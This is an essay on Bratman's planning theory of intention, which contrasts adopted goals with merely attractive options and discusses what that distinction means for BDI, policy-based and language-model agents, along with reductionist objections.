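# Adopted Goals and Attractive Options: Planning Theories of Intention and the Design of Artificial Agents

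## Wanting a goal, adopting it, and representing the difference

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the planning theory of intention in the 1980s. Its central claim is that settling on a goal puts an agent in a different state from finding the goal attractive, however strong the attraction. Artificial intelligence researchers almost immediately began using the theory to guide the design of programs that plan and act. Philosophers still dispute how fundamental the difference is, and engineers have since built many agents with no component that anyone would label "intention".

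In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Cariani describes someone who plans a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical. She has bought train tickets and booked a hotel. Then one of her favourite artists announces a concert in the Washington, D.C. area. Suppose the concert and the trip fall on the same weekend.

Before the traveller planned anything, she had desires, which are states that incline an agent toward an outcome. She might have wanted to see the musical, spend a quiet weekend at home and save money. She could want all of these at once, even though no single weekend would satisfy them all, because a desire alone does not settle what she will do. Each weekend she could imagine was then an attractive option, meaning a possible goal or action that an agent values but has not adopted. Deliberation is weighing such options in order to choose between them.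 When she settled on New York, seeing the musical became an adopted goal. This step is called goal adoption, and her state of being settled on the goal is an intention.

Once she had adopted the goal, she had to work out how to get there and where to sleep. Means-end reasoning is figuring out how to achieve a goal one has already adopted. It produces further intentions, such as to take a certain train and stay at a certain hotel. Together with the original intention, these form a plan, which is a set of intentions ordered as means and ends. Plans are usually incomplete. She may have chosen the hotel without thinking about where she will eat on Saturday, and she can reasonably leave that until she arrives.

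The word "plan" can cause confusion because it also refers to a set of steps that an agent may not have adopted, such as a guidebook's itinerary. A traveller may know exactly how to get to Washington for a concert without planning to go. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, distinguishes the state of having a plan from the abstract structure that several people's plans might share. Similarly, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, distinguish the plans an agent has adopted from the "recipes" it merely knows. Both works use "plan" alone for what the agent has adopted, and that usage is worth keeping.

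The news of the concert adds an attractive option, perhaps one that appeals to her more than the musical does, but she has not adopted it. She may not even consider it. She sees the announcement, remembers that she will be in New York, and reads on. This is an effect of commitment, the hold by which an intention excludes rival options, resists reopening and guides later reasoning. Or she may stop and think again. Reopening deliberation about an adopted goal is reconsideration, which Cariani distinguishes from revision. She can reconsider and still choose New York. She must revise only if she chooses Washington, in which case she drops the hotel and sells her ticket so that the rest of the plan fits the new goal. Reconsideration can also have other triggers, such as learning that the theatre has postponed the show or finding that she no longer enjoys musicals.

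### From philosophy of action to agent programs

When Bratman began publishing on intention, one common approach was what he called the desire-belief model, which reduces intentions to certain desires and beliefs. Bratman objected that people are "planning creatures" who settle matters in advance, sometimes between options they find equally attractive. He began with intentions about the future, whereas earlier philosophers had mostly begun with intentional action, such as starting a car on purpose. He chose future intentions because they show the state of being settled on an action separately from any bodily movement. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman 1987) presents the full theory.

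The 1988 paper brought these ideas into computer science. Bratman and his two colleagues, working at Stanford University and the research institute SRI International, thought that AI researchers and decision theorists had each addressed half of the problem. AI researchers had automated means-end reasoning by writing programs that searched for a sequence of actions leading to a given goal, but they had typically assumed that the world would not change during the search. Decision theorists had studied how to weigh alternatives, taking the alternatives as given. A working agent has to do both in limited time, because the longer it deliberates, the more likely the relevant facts are to change. Bratman and his colleagues proposed that adopted plans should limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do. According to Cariani, the paper has been cited about two thousand times.

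Programs based on this idea are called BDI agents, after their separate stores of beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe these as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. *Planning Agents* calls PRS, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987, the first implemented BDI architecture. A BDI travel assistant would keep the Washington concert in one store and the New York musical in another, and a programmer could inspect both stores.

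Two other kinds of agent do not come with such stores. The first follows a policy, which in decision theory and reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward) is a rule that gives an action, or odds over actions, for every situation. A policy for the trip might specify only that the agent boards the train on Saturday morning if it has a ticket. It need not mention a goal. The second is a language-model agent, a program trained to predict text and run in a loop in which it reasons, uses tools and acts over many steps. Such an agent may well write itself a list of things to do, but whether the list functions as a plan or is just more text requires investigation.

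### Three senses of "represented"

Whether an adopted goal must be represented differently from a merely attractive option depends partly on what "represented" means. The word has at least three senses in this debate.

In the plainest sense, a program explicitly represents a goal when its memory contains a separate item that marks the goal as adopted and that other processes can read and change. The architecture of Bratman and colleagues includes "fairly direct representations" of the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. The travel assistant's scheduling routine, for example, could look up "New York, this weekend" and skip searching for hotels in Washington. Whether other processes can read and change the item matters more than its label. If a programmer creates a field called "intention" that no other part of the program consults, the program will behave exactly as it would without the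 field.

Neither the traveller's brain nor a neural network, whose internal connections come from training, has labels written into it, but either may contain an internal state that investigators can identify and that causes behaviour. To find one in the traveller, they would look for something that is present once she has adopted New York as her goal and absent while New York is only her favourite. They would then alter it and see whether she considers Washington again. The first step is needed because a state that rose and fell with the appeal of New York would predict the trip rather well but still be a measure of desire. The second is needed because a state that reliably appeared at the moment of adoption might be a by-product, with no influence on what happens next.

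In its weakest sense, representation is only a pattern in what the agent does. The traveller books a room, turns down an invitation for the same weekend and stops reading concert listings. An observer who knows nothing of her brain can reasonably describe her as committed to New York. But an agent with no intentions could often produce the same pattern. Once the traveller has paid for the train and the hotel, going to New York costs her less than switching, so an agent that weighed every option afresh each morning would often stick with New York too. To tell the two agents apart, we need cases in which they would act differently, such as one where switching has become the better choice by the agent's own values, even after counting cancellation costs, and the agent keeps to the plan without reconsidering it.

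Some philosophers doubt that intention is a separate mental state. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes another position, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, on which intending to go to New York is not a mental state but a way of already being embarked on going. Cariani thinks that a designer of artificial agents can set aside whether intentions reduce to other states, because intentions and "mere" desires have different functions in the architecture, and that is reason enough to represent intentions separately. This seems right for items in a program's memory, since a programmer can give a compound of desire and belief its own entry as easily as anything else. It helps much less with brains and trained networks, where it is still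 an open question what the system contains.

### Four readings of "must"

"Must" is ambiguous too, and here the ambiguity does more damage, because evidence for one reading is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

Someone who distinguishes intending from wanting may be making a claim about the concept of intention, namely that no state counts as intending to go to New York unless it differs from wanting to go. Philosophers defend or attack such claims by arguing over cases, but how people ordinarily talk is also relevant. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) gave participants sentences with the verb missing and a list of verbs to choose from. One sentence concerned a woman who might move to Europe. When it added that she had already given notice, 84 percent chose "plan", "intend" or "decide" over a verb of desire such as "want" or "hope". Only 41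 percent did so when it added just that the move would be next year, and 15 percent when the move was a childhood dream for "some day". Another item resembled the traveller's situation. A man likes the band U2, but the speaker doubts that he (blank) to go to the concert, since he has not bought tickets. Here 83 percent supplied a verb of intention, because the missing tickets were a reason to doubt that he had decided to go but not that he liked the band.

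The Europe sentences differ in how remote the move is as well as in how committed the woman seems, so the percentages do not isolate commitment. The pattern is still hard to reconcile with the idea that English speakers treat intending as a stronger kind of wanting. It does not show whether the people described this way have a separate internal state, a question Malle and Knobe explicitly set aside.

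A claim about rationality says that an agent who treated adopted goals as ordinary desires would be making a mistake. Bratman gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball today and wants to finish a paper today, but knows there is time for only one. This person can rationally want to do both, but is open to criticism for intending to do both. Support for this kind of claim has to come mainly from arguments about why the criticism is fair. Experiments can show whether people avoid inconsistent intentions, but if most people had them, that might only mean that most people are irrational in this respect. Philosophers also disagree about whether the demand for consistent intentions is genuine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both Bratman's defence of it, which appeals to the long-run benefits of being an agent who meets it, and the reply that such demands are a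 "myth" and that there are only the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another.

Another claim is that the distinction is useful because time and computing power are limited. An agent that has adopted New York as its goal can ignore most of the weekend's other possibilities with little computation. Simulations can test this by giving two programs the same budget of computation, letting only one hold on to adopted goals, and comparing how they do. But the claim depends on the budget. Cariani quotes an early study in which Pollack and Ringuette concede that a separate filtering process "may be redundant" where deliberation is extremely simple. So faster machines could in principle remove the need for commitment in some tasks. Cariani doubts that they will do so in general, and points to open-ended activities, such as choosing when to change the subject of a conversation or finishing a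 half-written script, where nobody can list the options, let alone compute their values.

In a later paper on the stability of intentions, Bratman suggests that the claims about rationality and about limited resources may call for different standards. The two are easily confused because Bratman and colleagues speak of a "rational agent" whose resources are limited. He defends one account of when it is reasonable for reflective human planners to stand by an intention, and conjectures that another, a two-tier consequentialism, may better suit the design of artificial ones. Broadly, this second account judges an agent's general habits of reconsideration by their results, and each particular decision by whether it comes from good habits. If the conjecture is correct, a good design for a machine need not be a good theory of how a person ought to reason.

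Finally, "must" can express an inference about a particular system, as when we conclude that a traveller who keeps refusing invitations must have made up her mind. This is a factual claim, and none of the others entails it. An agent might badly need stable commitments and have none; many people who would gain from saving money, for example, have never planned to save any. Conversely, discovering a separate state for adopted goals in some network would not show that rationality requires one. The relevant evidence depends on the sense of "represented". For a BDI agent, one can read the source code and trace which processes use the store of intentions. For a trained network, investigators have to measure internal states and intervene on them. A language-model agent that writes out its plans falls in between, because anyone can read the list, but reading it does not reveal whether it affects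 what the agent does. One way to find out is to delete or change an entry halfway through a task and see whether the agent's next steps change.

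## Bratman's argument that intentions are not desires

Someone who raises an arm to hail a cab wants a cab and believes that raising an arm will bring one. On the desire-belief model, the intention is just this desire and belief, suitably connected to the movement. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman calls this a "glue theory" of intention and challenges it with an ordinary example. He is away from home and intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday. Until Sunday there is no action to connect the desire and belief to, yet the intention already has effects. Bratman argues that intentions are not desires largely by describing these effects and pointing out that desires do not have them.

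He begins by asking why people form such intentions at all, rather than waiting to decide when the time comes. One reason is that deliberation takes time, and there may not be enough of it when he has to act. If he decides on Thursday, he can think carefully then and act on that decision on Sunday. The other reason is coordination, since he has to fit the flight around the rest of his weekend and his spouse has to arrange to meet him when he arrives. If she knew only that he wanted to fly home on Sunday, she would have little basis for planning, because he might also want to stay another night.

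### What an intention adds to a desire

Desires and intentions both favour action, and philosophers class both as "pro-attitudes". According to Bratman (1987), intentions also involve a commitment that desires lack, which has two sides, one concerned with controlling conduct and the other with reasoning.

Control is the simpler of these. Suppose he plans to take a cab at 6 p.m. on Sunday. When he sees that it is six, he will normally take one, or at least try to. Someone who merely wants to take a cab at six can see the time, have a cab waiting at the door, and still stay because he wants something else more, and there is nothing wrong with that. A desire influences action by competing with other desires, and it may lose, whereas an intention has normally settled what to do before the time comes to act.

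In reasoning, an intention settles a question. Once someone has decided to fly on Sunday, they can take the flight as given when they think about everything else. The philosopher Donald Davidson treated an intention for the future as a judgement that some action is desirable. Bratman objects in *Davidson's Theory of Intention* that this makes intentions a by-product of reasoning, with no significant part in what the agent works out next. He thinks much of their importance lies in what they contribute afterwards.

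The airport example shows what plans contribute to deliberation. A traveler plans to fly on Sunday evening, so he needs a way to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend then, so he rules it out. This leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting. He weighs his desires only at this stage, comparing speed and convenience with cost. His plans gave him the problem to solve and also excluded one of the solutions, an effect that Bratman calls a "filter of admissibility".

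The filter removes the limousine because it conflicts with his other plans, regardless of its merits. If he had merely wanted to see his friend, the limousine would have remained an option, and he would have had to weigh its benefits against an afternoon with his friend. Because he has settled on the meeting, he can skip that comparison. The planning theory adds intentions without removing desires, which still determine his choice between the cab and the bus and presumably influenced his decision to fly home in the first place.

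None of this would help much if he reopened the decision to fly every hour. An intention therefore has to resist reconsideration by default, and Bratman treats this resistance as part of what makes a state an intention. Bratman imagines having chosen the theatre over a piano concert. If he comes to believe that he cannot get to the theatre, he has to reconsider, since he cannot rationally intend what he believes he cannot do. If he learns of another reason for going, he has no cause to reconsider. In harder cases, he might arrive to find that the tickets cost more than he expected, or hear on the way about a string quartet that he could attend instead. Someone with only a desire for the theatre would weigh it again. Someone who intends to go may reasonably buy the ticket and walk in, even if he would have changed his mind had he reconsidered. For Bratman, this possibility is central to the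 idea that intentions involve a distinctive commitment.

### Partial plans and the demands on them

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman restates the theory using the example of a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. He needs to get an airline ticket before then, and the plan rules out getting one to Paris instead. He can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. Such plans stay partial because people can work out only so many details in advance, and because they often know too little for it to be worthwhile.

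Cariani separates two ways a plan can be partial, using a plan to feed a family of four for a weekend. The plan can omit details that must be settled when it is carried out. For example, the cook intends to buy cheese but not a specific number of grams. The plan can also leave timing open. The cook must get the food before cooking it, but can put the pasta and the oil in the cart in either order. Skill allows further omissions. Bratman describes a basketball player who intends to shoot a jump shot and knows that this requires stopping on his left foot. He need not intend to stop on his left foot, because his plans need only be as detailed as his skills require. A short plan can therefore produce intricate behaviour, much of which the agent did not separately intend.

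Plans also have levels. The visit to Boston is at the top, the flight is below it, and booking the flight is lower still, so an agent can change a means while keeping the end. If the Tuesday flight is full, he looks for another one without reconsidering whether to see his sister.

A plan of this kind can coordinate an agent's activities only if its parts fit together. Bratman's 1984 paper calls a set of intentions weakly consistent if the agent could combine them in an internally consistent plan, one she could carry out in full. The set is strongly consistent if she could carry out the whole plan while all of her beliefs are true. Intentions to leave a café at four and board a limousine at half past four are weakly consistent, but they are not strongly consistent for someone who believes that the limousine leaves from a place an hour away. Bratman holds that rational intentions should, other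 things equal, be strongly consistent, because a plan has to work in the actual world, and the agent's beliefs are her guide to that world.

The other demand is means-end coherence, which requires an agent to have settled, at any moment, on the means and preliminary steps she believes her plan requires by then. A month before the trip, the Boston traveller need not know how he will reach his sister's house. But he is incoherent if he still intends to visit her, believes he must therefore buy a ticket today, and does not intend to buy one today. If he merely desires to visit her, he can know that going requires a ticket by tonight and still not intend to buy one, without being incoherent.

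The same contrast explains why, in Bratman's example of the basketball game and the unfinished paper, wanting both is normal but intending both is a fault. Suppose the man in the hotel intends both to take the afternoon limousine and to see his friend. He reserves a seat, tells his friend when to expect him, and starts arranging the rest of the day around each. At least one set of arrangements must fail, and he was in a position to know this from the start. If he had only wanted both, no harm would have come of it, because he would not have made arrangements based on either desire.

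Strong consistency requires an agent's beliefs to leave the intended action possible, but it does not require him to believe that he will do it. The philosophers H. P. Grice and Gilbert Harman held that anyone who intends to do something must believe that he will do it. That would explain why it sounds odd to say that you intend to go to a concert but may not go. Bratman offers a counterexample from his own life. He plans to stop at a bookstore on the way home, but he knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and forget. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, but he still plans to stop, and his beliefs leave that possible.

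He also rejects the compromise that intending to do something involves believing one will more likely than not succeed. Rational intentions should be agglomerative, meaning that if it is rational to intend A and rational to intend B, it should not be irrational to intend both. But if a person thinks she has a 60 percent chance of completing each of two independent errands, she should give herself only a 36 percent chance (0.6 × 0.6) of completing both. On the compromise view, she could rationally intend each errand but not both, which would make it hard to explain how people combine small plans into larger ones.

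### Aiming at two targets

Bratman uses a series of examples about video games to argue against what he calls the Simple View, which holds that whoever does something intentionally must intend to do it.

A player tries to guide a "missile" into a target. The game is difficult and he doubts he will succeed, but he is skilled, and he hits the target in just the way he was trying to. He hits it intentionally, so the Simple View implies that he intended to hit it, which seems acceptable.

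Next, suppose he is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He hits target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. But he tried just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, so he must have intended to hit that as well. This is also no problem for the Simple View, because for all he knew he could have hit both.

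Finally, suppose he knows that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. If both missiles are about to strike at the same time, the machines shut down. Hitting either target earns a reward. He decides to play both games because this improves his chance of hitting something by enough to outweigh the risk of a shutdown. Bratman gives no figures, but if each missile independently has a 20 percent chance of being on course, playing one game gives a 20 percent chance of the reward. Playing both gives 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 percent, with a 4 percent chance of shutting down the machines. If the missiles' chances are equal and independent, playing both gives a better chance of the reward whenever each missile's chance of being on course is below one half.

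He plays both and hits target 1. The argument against the Simple View then goes as follows:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intends to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 is exactly the same, so he also intends to hit target 2.
4. He knows that he cannot hit both, so these intentions are not strongly consistent, and it is irrational to have them.
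5. Yet it is perfectly reasonable to give each game a try.

If the player is rational, he does not have both intentions. Since nothing in his attitudes favours one target over the other, he has neither, so he has hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it.

A defender of the Simple View could say that the consistency requirement applies only to intentions about the future. Bratman replies that the player may have planned that morning to play these games, and the intention is still part of his plan when the time comes to act on it. Similarly, no one thinks that consistency matters less for beliefs about the present than for beliefs about the future. A defender could also say that the prospect of the reward justifies having inconsistent intentions. But to pursue the reward, the player only needs to try to hit each target, which he can do without intending to hit each.

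The claim that he hits target 1 intentionally is more open to objection. One might say that he intentionally hits one or other of the two targets, and it just happens to be target 1. That seems too weak, because he watches target 1, adjusts what one hand is doing according to what he sees there, and stops when he sees that he has hit it. The weaker description would suit someone with a single gun and only enough skill to shoot in the vicinity of two neighbouring targets.

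*Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'* contends that Bratman's argument still fails, but accepts that there are probably other reasons to reject the Simple View. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reason is that people sometimes do intentionally what they merely foresee as an effect of what they intend. This is enough to refute the Simple View, but it cannot replace Bratman's video game example, which is supposed to show that a person can aim at a result, and bring it about by skill, without intending it. Someone who merely foresees an effect is not aiming at it. If Bratman's argument fails, this stronger conclusion loses its main support, even though the Simple View is still false.

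Bratman suggests that the player may intend to try to hit each target, to hit each if he can, or just to hit one of the two. He introduces the term "motivational potential" for everything that a person might do intentionally while carrying out an intention, given her desires and beliefs. Hitting target 1 is within the motivational potential of the player's intention, but it isn't what he intends. As Bratman says himself, the term is a placeholder. It labels the difference between what people intend and what they do intentionally but doesn't explain it. He sketches an explanation on which people do something intentionally if they want to do it, therefore intend to try, and then succeed in the way they were trying to, through the relevant skills.

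This result makes it harder to infer adopted goals from behaviour. The player steers towards target 1, corrects his errors and stops when he succeeds. Observers would ordinarily take these as signs of a goal, yet if Bratman is right, the player has not adopted the goal of hitting target 1. Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and it is natural to think the same of intending, but Bratman also looks at the rest of the player's planning. If the player had intended to hit target 1, he would have had to rule out hitting target 2, and he did not. Nor could he sensibly plan his afternoon around having hit target 1. Pursuit alone is therefore not enough evidence that someone has adopted a goal. The evidence also has to include what the goal excludes and what further planning it prompts.

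The difference between intending to hit a target and intending to try matters a good deal in the linked games, because the player can consistently intend to try for each target but cannot consistently intend to hit each. With only one game, the difference is hard to detect. The example does not show that goal-directed action can occur with no intention at all, since the player has still adopted at least the goal of trying. In a footnote, Bratman considers a person who reaches up and catches a ball thrown unexpectedly. He thinks the person catches it intentionally, but he leaves open whether any intention is involved.

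### Choosing between equally good options

People usually adopt the goals that attract them most, which makes it hard to tell whether the adoption or the attraction explains what they do next. Cases where two options are equally attractive help to separate these explanations. In the traditional example, Buridan's ass stands between two equally good piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Ulatowski (2021), in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan’s Ass*, describes the problem more generally as one in which an agent can choose only one of two options, prefers neither to the other, and would rather have either than nothing.

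Bratman argues against Davidson's theory with a case in which he has time to stop at only one of two bookstores and finds them equally attractive. If intending to stop at a store is just judging that stopping there would be at least as desirable as the alternative, then he intends to stop at both, which is irrational because he knows he cannot do both. If intending instead requires judging that one stop would be more desirable than the other, then he intends to stop at neither and can form no intention until something breaks the tie.

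In practice, people in this position just pick one. He might pick the store whose sign looks nearer, or whose name came to mind first, while still believing that the other would be just as good. He then works out a route to the store he has picked, thinks about where to leave his bicycle, and does not check when the other one closes. A change in his judgement cannot explain this planning, because he still finds the stores equally attractive. This is perhaps the clearest of the arguments for distinguishing intentions from desires, because it changes only whether he has adopted an option, not how attractive the option is.

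A critic could reply that picking a store slightly strengthens his desire for it. But then hearing about a slightly larger discount at the other store should change his mind, whereas on the planning theory he would normally not even compare the two. A larger increase in desire, protected from comparison with other desires, would fit his behaviour better. It would also play much of the role that Bratman assigns to intention, though defenders of the desire-belief model may be happy to accept that description.

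Exact ties are probably rare, but the argument also applies to incommensurable options, which no common scale can rank. Careers in medicine and music may be an example. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare mention such options alongside ties, and cite these cases as a reason to think that intentions are not beliefs either. A person's beliefs about the two careers may leave entirely open which one she will pursue until she settles it by forming an intention.

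Ulatowski argues that adding plans to a theory of practical reasoning does not solve Buridan's problem. That seems correct if a solution must determine which option the agent should choose, since existing plans that fit either bookstore equally well do not help the agent pick one. But the argument for a distinct state of intention requires only that agents do pick, and that picking leaves them in a state that guides their later planning.

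### A difference of role

In the 1984 paper, Bratman describes his argument against the desire-belief model as "only indirect". He sketches part of a theory of intention without that model, and the plausibility of the result is supposed to count against the model. He also says that the case for intention as a distinct state depends on regularities connecting what people intend with how they then reason and act. For example, a runner who intends to reach the track by nine works out how to get there and then acts on her beliefs about where it is. People who notice that their intentions conflict tend to revise them. These are claims about human psychology, and observation could count against them. Ordinary use of the word "intentionally" is a poorer guide, because people use it partly to decide whom to hold responsible.

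If the regularities hold, intentions and desires have different roles, but they need not be different parts of the agent. A restaurant reservation, for example, keeps a table from other customers and leads the staff to set enough places. A line in a book, a card on the table, or a waiter's memory could fill this role, and someone who knew only how the staff treated the table could not tell which one did. Similarly, we cannot tell from the role of an intention what in the agent fills it.

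Bratman makes a comparable allowance in his account of acting together. He builds shared intention from five elements, including each person's intention that they act together, but he claims only that these elements are sufficient, so other psychological mechanisms might play the same role. Many philosophers nevertheless take intending to be a mental state in its own right. *Disjunctivism about Intending* calls the view that intending is a plan-like state "overwhelmingly predominant" but rejects it.

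The theory also allows for agents that have no intentions. "Not all goal-directed agents are planning agents," Bratman writes, "but we are." An agent that weighed every option afresh, for example, would still consider the afternoon limousine when it had to get from the hotel to the airport. It would reject the limousine only if it judged meeting the friend to be better, and it would have to repeat the comparison whenever the limousine became available.

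## The case against a separate state of intention

Most philosophers who reject a separate state of intention accept that people settle matters in advance and plan accordingly, but deny that this requires a third basic kind of mental state besides belief and desire. Some reduce intentions to combinations of desires and beliefs, and others to beliefs of a special kind. Donald Davidson came to identify intentions with judgements about what is desirable. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi treats them as goals at a late stage of processing.

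An example from Bratman is a good test of all these views. He wants to go to Tanner library at noon more than he wants to do anything else, but he does not regard the matter as settled, because he is still seriously considering taking the afternoon off and going to a concert. He therefore does not yet intend to go to the library, and a successful reduction has to identify what he lacks beyond the strongest desire.

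### Intending as judging

Davidson's early account of intention did not include a state of intending. He argued in 1963 that when James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, the phrase "the intention with which" does not refer to anything in James. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the phrase is a way of redescribing what he does. This account works only when there is an action to redescribe. In "Intending", Davidson (1978) considers someone who intends to build a squirrel house but may never even try. He called this "pure intending" and wanted to account for it without appealing to mysterious acts of the will.

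*Davidson on pure intending* (Speaks, 2009) lists mental states that intention might be identified with, including believing that one will act, wanting to act, and judging an action desirable all things considered. Davidson found fault with each. A man pressing hard on a stack of carbon paper can intend to make ten legible copies while doubting that he will succeed. People often want to do things they don't intend to do. A weak-willed person may judge one action better, all things considered, but intend another.

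Davidson's own proposal is that an intention is simply an all-out judgement, which he distinguishes from a prima facie one. A prima facie judgement is that an action is desirable in so far as it has some feature. For example, going to the library is desirable in so far as it is quiet, and going to the concert in so far as it is fun. Someone can make any number of these judgements about incompatible actions. *Pure Intentions* connects the idea to Anscombe, who observed that a hundred incompatible things help one avoid a car crash, so nobody could sanely accept that one should do them all. An all-out judgement has no such qualification, as when someone judges that going to the library is desirable.

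This gives the right answer about the library, since Bratman sees something good in each option and has made no all-out judgement. It is less clear that Davidson avoids a separate state of intention. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, reads him as an anti-reductionist who treats intention as an irreducible state of the person. There is much to support this reading. Someone who is still undecided may already think, without qualification, that going to the library would be good. If an all-out judgement differs from that opinion only because the person has settled on going, it is just intention under another name. If it differs in how desirable the action seems, the two equally attractive bookstores are again a problem.

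### Desires with something added

Robert Audi's 1973 account treats an intention as a want that is stronger than its rivals, combined with a belief about what one will do. The library example is a problem for this account because Bratman might know himself well enough to predict that he will end up at Tanner. He would then have both the want and the belief while still undecided.

Michael Ridge designed his account, in *Humean Intentions* (1998), to deal with this kind of case. Tolvanen (2019), in *Intentions in tension*, a master's thesis on the reducibility of intentions, sets out Ridge's conditions. A person intends to do something, F, if and only if:

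- (a) she desires to do F;
- (b) she does not believe that doing F is beyond her control;
- (c) her desire to do F is predominant, which means that there is no other act G that she desires at least as much, does not believe to be beyond her control, and believes she must refrain from in order to do F;
- (d) she desires not to deliberate any more about whether to do F unless new, relevant information comes to light.

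Bratman meets the first three conditions with respect to the library. If he is happy to go on thinking about the concert, he fails the fourth, so Ridge can agree that he has no intention yet.

Condition (d) requires a desire, and Ridge counts a person as desiring something if she is disposed either to take whatever means she believes necessary for it or to feel pleasure on coming to believe that it is so. Tolvanen points out that the second alternative makes (d) too weak. An indecisive person who would be delighted to learn that she had stopped deliberating meets the condition, but she may still deliberate all night. He also notes that her desire to stop could be weaker than her desire to continue, though Ridge could fix that by requiring the desire in (d) to be predominant too.

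Sinhababu, who is also a reductionist, objects to Ridge's account. He thinks that desires direct attention to whatever bears on their satisfaction, so people who desired not to deliberate would watch their own minds for signs of deliberation. But people who have made a decision mostly just stop thinking about it. Someone with a free afternoon might also be indifferent to further deliberation, and Ridge would have to deny that such a person intends anything.

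Ties are a further problem. Condition (c) requires that the person desire no rival option equally, so someone who finds two bookstores equally attractive and picks one does not count as intending to go there, unless picking it also makes him want it more.

Sinhababu's own account has no desire about deliberation. He offers conditions that are sufficient for intending that something be the case, and claims that human intentions are in fact built this way. For some behaviour B and some situation S:

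1. the person desires the outcome;
2. she believes that S will obtain, and that doing B in S would make the outcome more likely;
3. if she believed that S obtained, this desire and belief would produce enough motivational force to make her start doing B, without further practical reasoning.

Motivational force is the strength of a desire multiplied by the expected rise in the probability of satisfying it. For example, a basketball player might want a basket with a strength of 100 and think a desperate shot from beyond halfway would raise the chance of one from 0 to 2 percent. The force in favour of shooting is then 2. If nothing opposes it, he shoots, and he intends the ball to go in although he expects it to miss. This account also answers a puzzle McGinn raises in *Degrees of Intention*, which is why intending seems to be all or nothing when desires and beliefs come in degrees. On Sinhababu's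 view, the force comes in degrees, but it either would start the action or would not.

The library example fails condition 3 because, if Bratman noticed that it was noon, he would keep weighing the library against the concert. Sinhababu explains that a person can have a desire and a relevant belief without yet having combined them, and that combining them takes a further step of practical reasoning. According to Tolvanen, Sinhababu's later version, from 2017, includes this step in the conditions. King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, asks how desires and beliefs combine, and wants a clearer account of how intention differs from practical reasoning. The reduction still includes a transition from wanting to intending, which it places in the connections between existing states.

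### Can desires do the work of commitment?

Bratman argued that intentions control conduct, resist reconsideration and guide further reasoning in ways that desires do not. Sinhababu replies that a desire paired with a belief about means does control conduct, and that desires prompt means-end reasoning by directing attention. For example, someone may know all the facts he needs to work out how to enter his house without a key, but never put them together until he is locked out and wants to get in.

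He divides resistance to reconsideration into two phenomena. The first is that people do not constantly reopen their decisions, which he thinks needs little explanation because they do not constantly reopen their beliefs either. The second is that an intention excludes conflicting intentions, which he explains by beliefs about the future. Suppose that at 8 a.m. Mike has no wish to go to the library, but believes that at noon he will form an intention to go and act on it. Mike will not plan to be elsewhere at noon, for the same reason that he will not plan to issue a papal bull at noon if he believes he won't be Pope.

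Sinhababu's explanation is ingenious and probably covers a lot of ordinary planning, but it makes exclusion depend on expecting to act. Bratman's forgetful cyclist plans to stop at a bookstore without believing that he will. If he is asked to be across town at that time, the planning theory predicts that he will treat his afternoon as taken, while Sinhababu's explanation predicts that his plan will exclude much less. This difference gives the reductionist the best chance of an advantage in evidence as well as simplicity, since one could test whether people's plans exclude less as their confidence in carrying them out falls.

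Sinhababu also claims that his view better explains why some intentions are more stable than others. A hungry man's intention to eat three pies may weaken as the first one fills him up. In another example, Susie has thought things through and intends to leave Robert tonight. She knows that he will plead with her and how blue his eyes are. When she sees him, she changes her mind, though she has learned nothing new. According to Sinhababu, vivid images strengthen desires, so intentions made of desires change as the desires do.

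The example also shows that his third condition is ambiguous. Susie wants to stay with Robert and expects him to invite her into the bedroom. Suppose she would accept at once. If condition 3 concerns what she would do on actually being invited, then she already intends to stay, and her decision to leave was never an intention. But Sinhababu clearly thinks that she did intend to leave. So the condition must concern what her desires, at their present strength, would move her to do if she merely came to believe that the moment had arrived. On that reading she did intend to leave, but only because she is now more strongly moved to leave than to stay.

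In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton describes resolutions as intentions that people form to hold out against desires they expect to have later. A smoker who has resolved to quit may want a cigarette more than anything else and still intend not to have one. Holton argues that the smoker can keep his resolution through willpower, which takes effort and is not simply acting on the strongest desire. If so, having an intention cannot consist in having a predominant desire. Reductionists can reply that the smoker also wants to keep his resolutions, and that this desire and his desire to quit together outweigh the craving. The feeling of effort does not settle the matter, because a close contest between desires might also feel effortful.

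Cariani cites Holton both for a critique of reduction and for psychological evidence that people have states with the broad features of intentions. Such evidence would show that people commit themselves, but Sinhababu can accept that and still claim that these states consist of desires and beliefs.

### Intention as a kind of belief

Cognitivist views hold that an intention is a belief, or that a belief is a large part of it. Harman treated the belief that one will act as part of intending to act. Kieran Setiya identifies an intention for the future with a "desire-like belief" that one is hereby going to do something. J. David Velleman also builds intentions from beliefs, and gives a central role to a desire for self-knowledge. According to Tolvanen, Velleman's account is reductive and Setiya's is not, so not every cognitivist opposes a distinct state of intention.

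Cognitivism fits the library example, at least at first. Bratman has not made up his mind, so he normally won't believe that he is going to Tanner. If he does believe it, as a prediction about his own habits, he doesn't settle the question by forming that belief, and the belief isn't "desire-like" in Setiya's sense.

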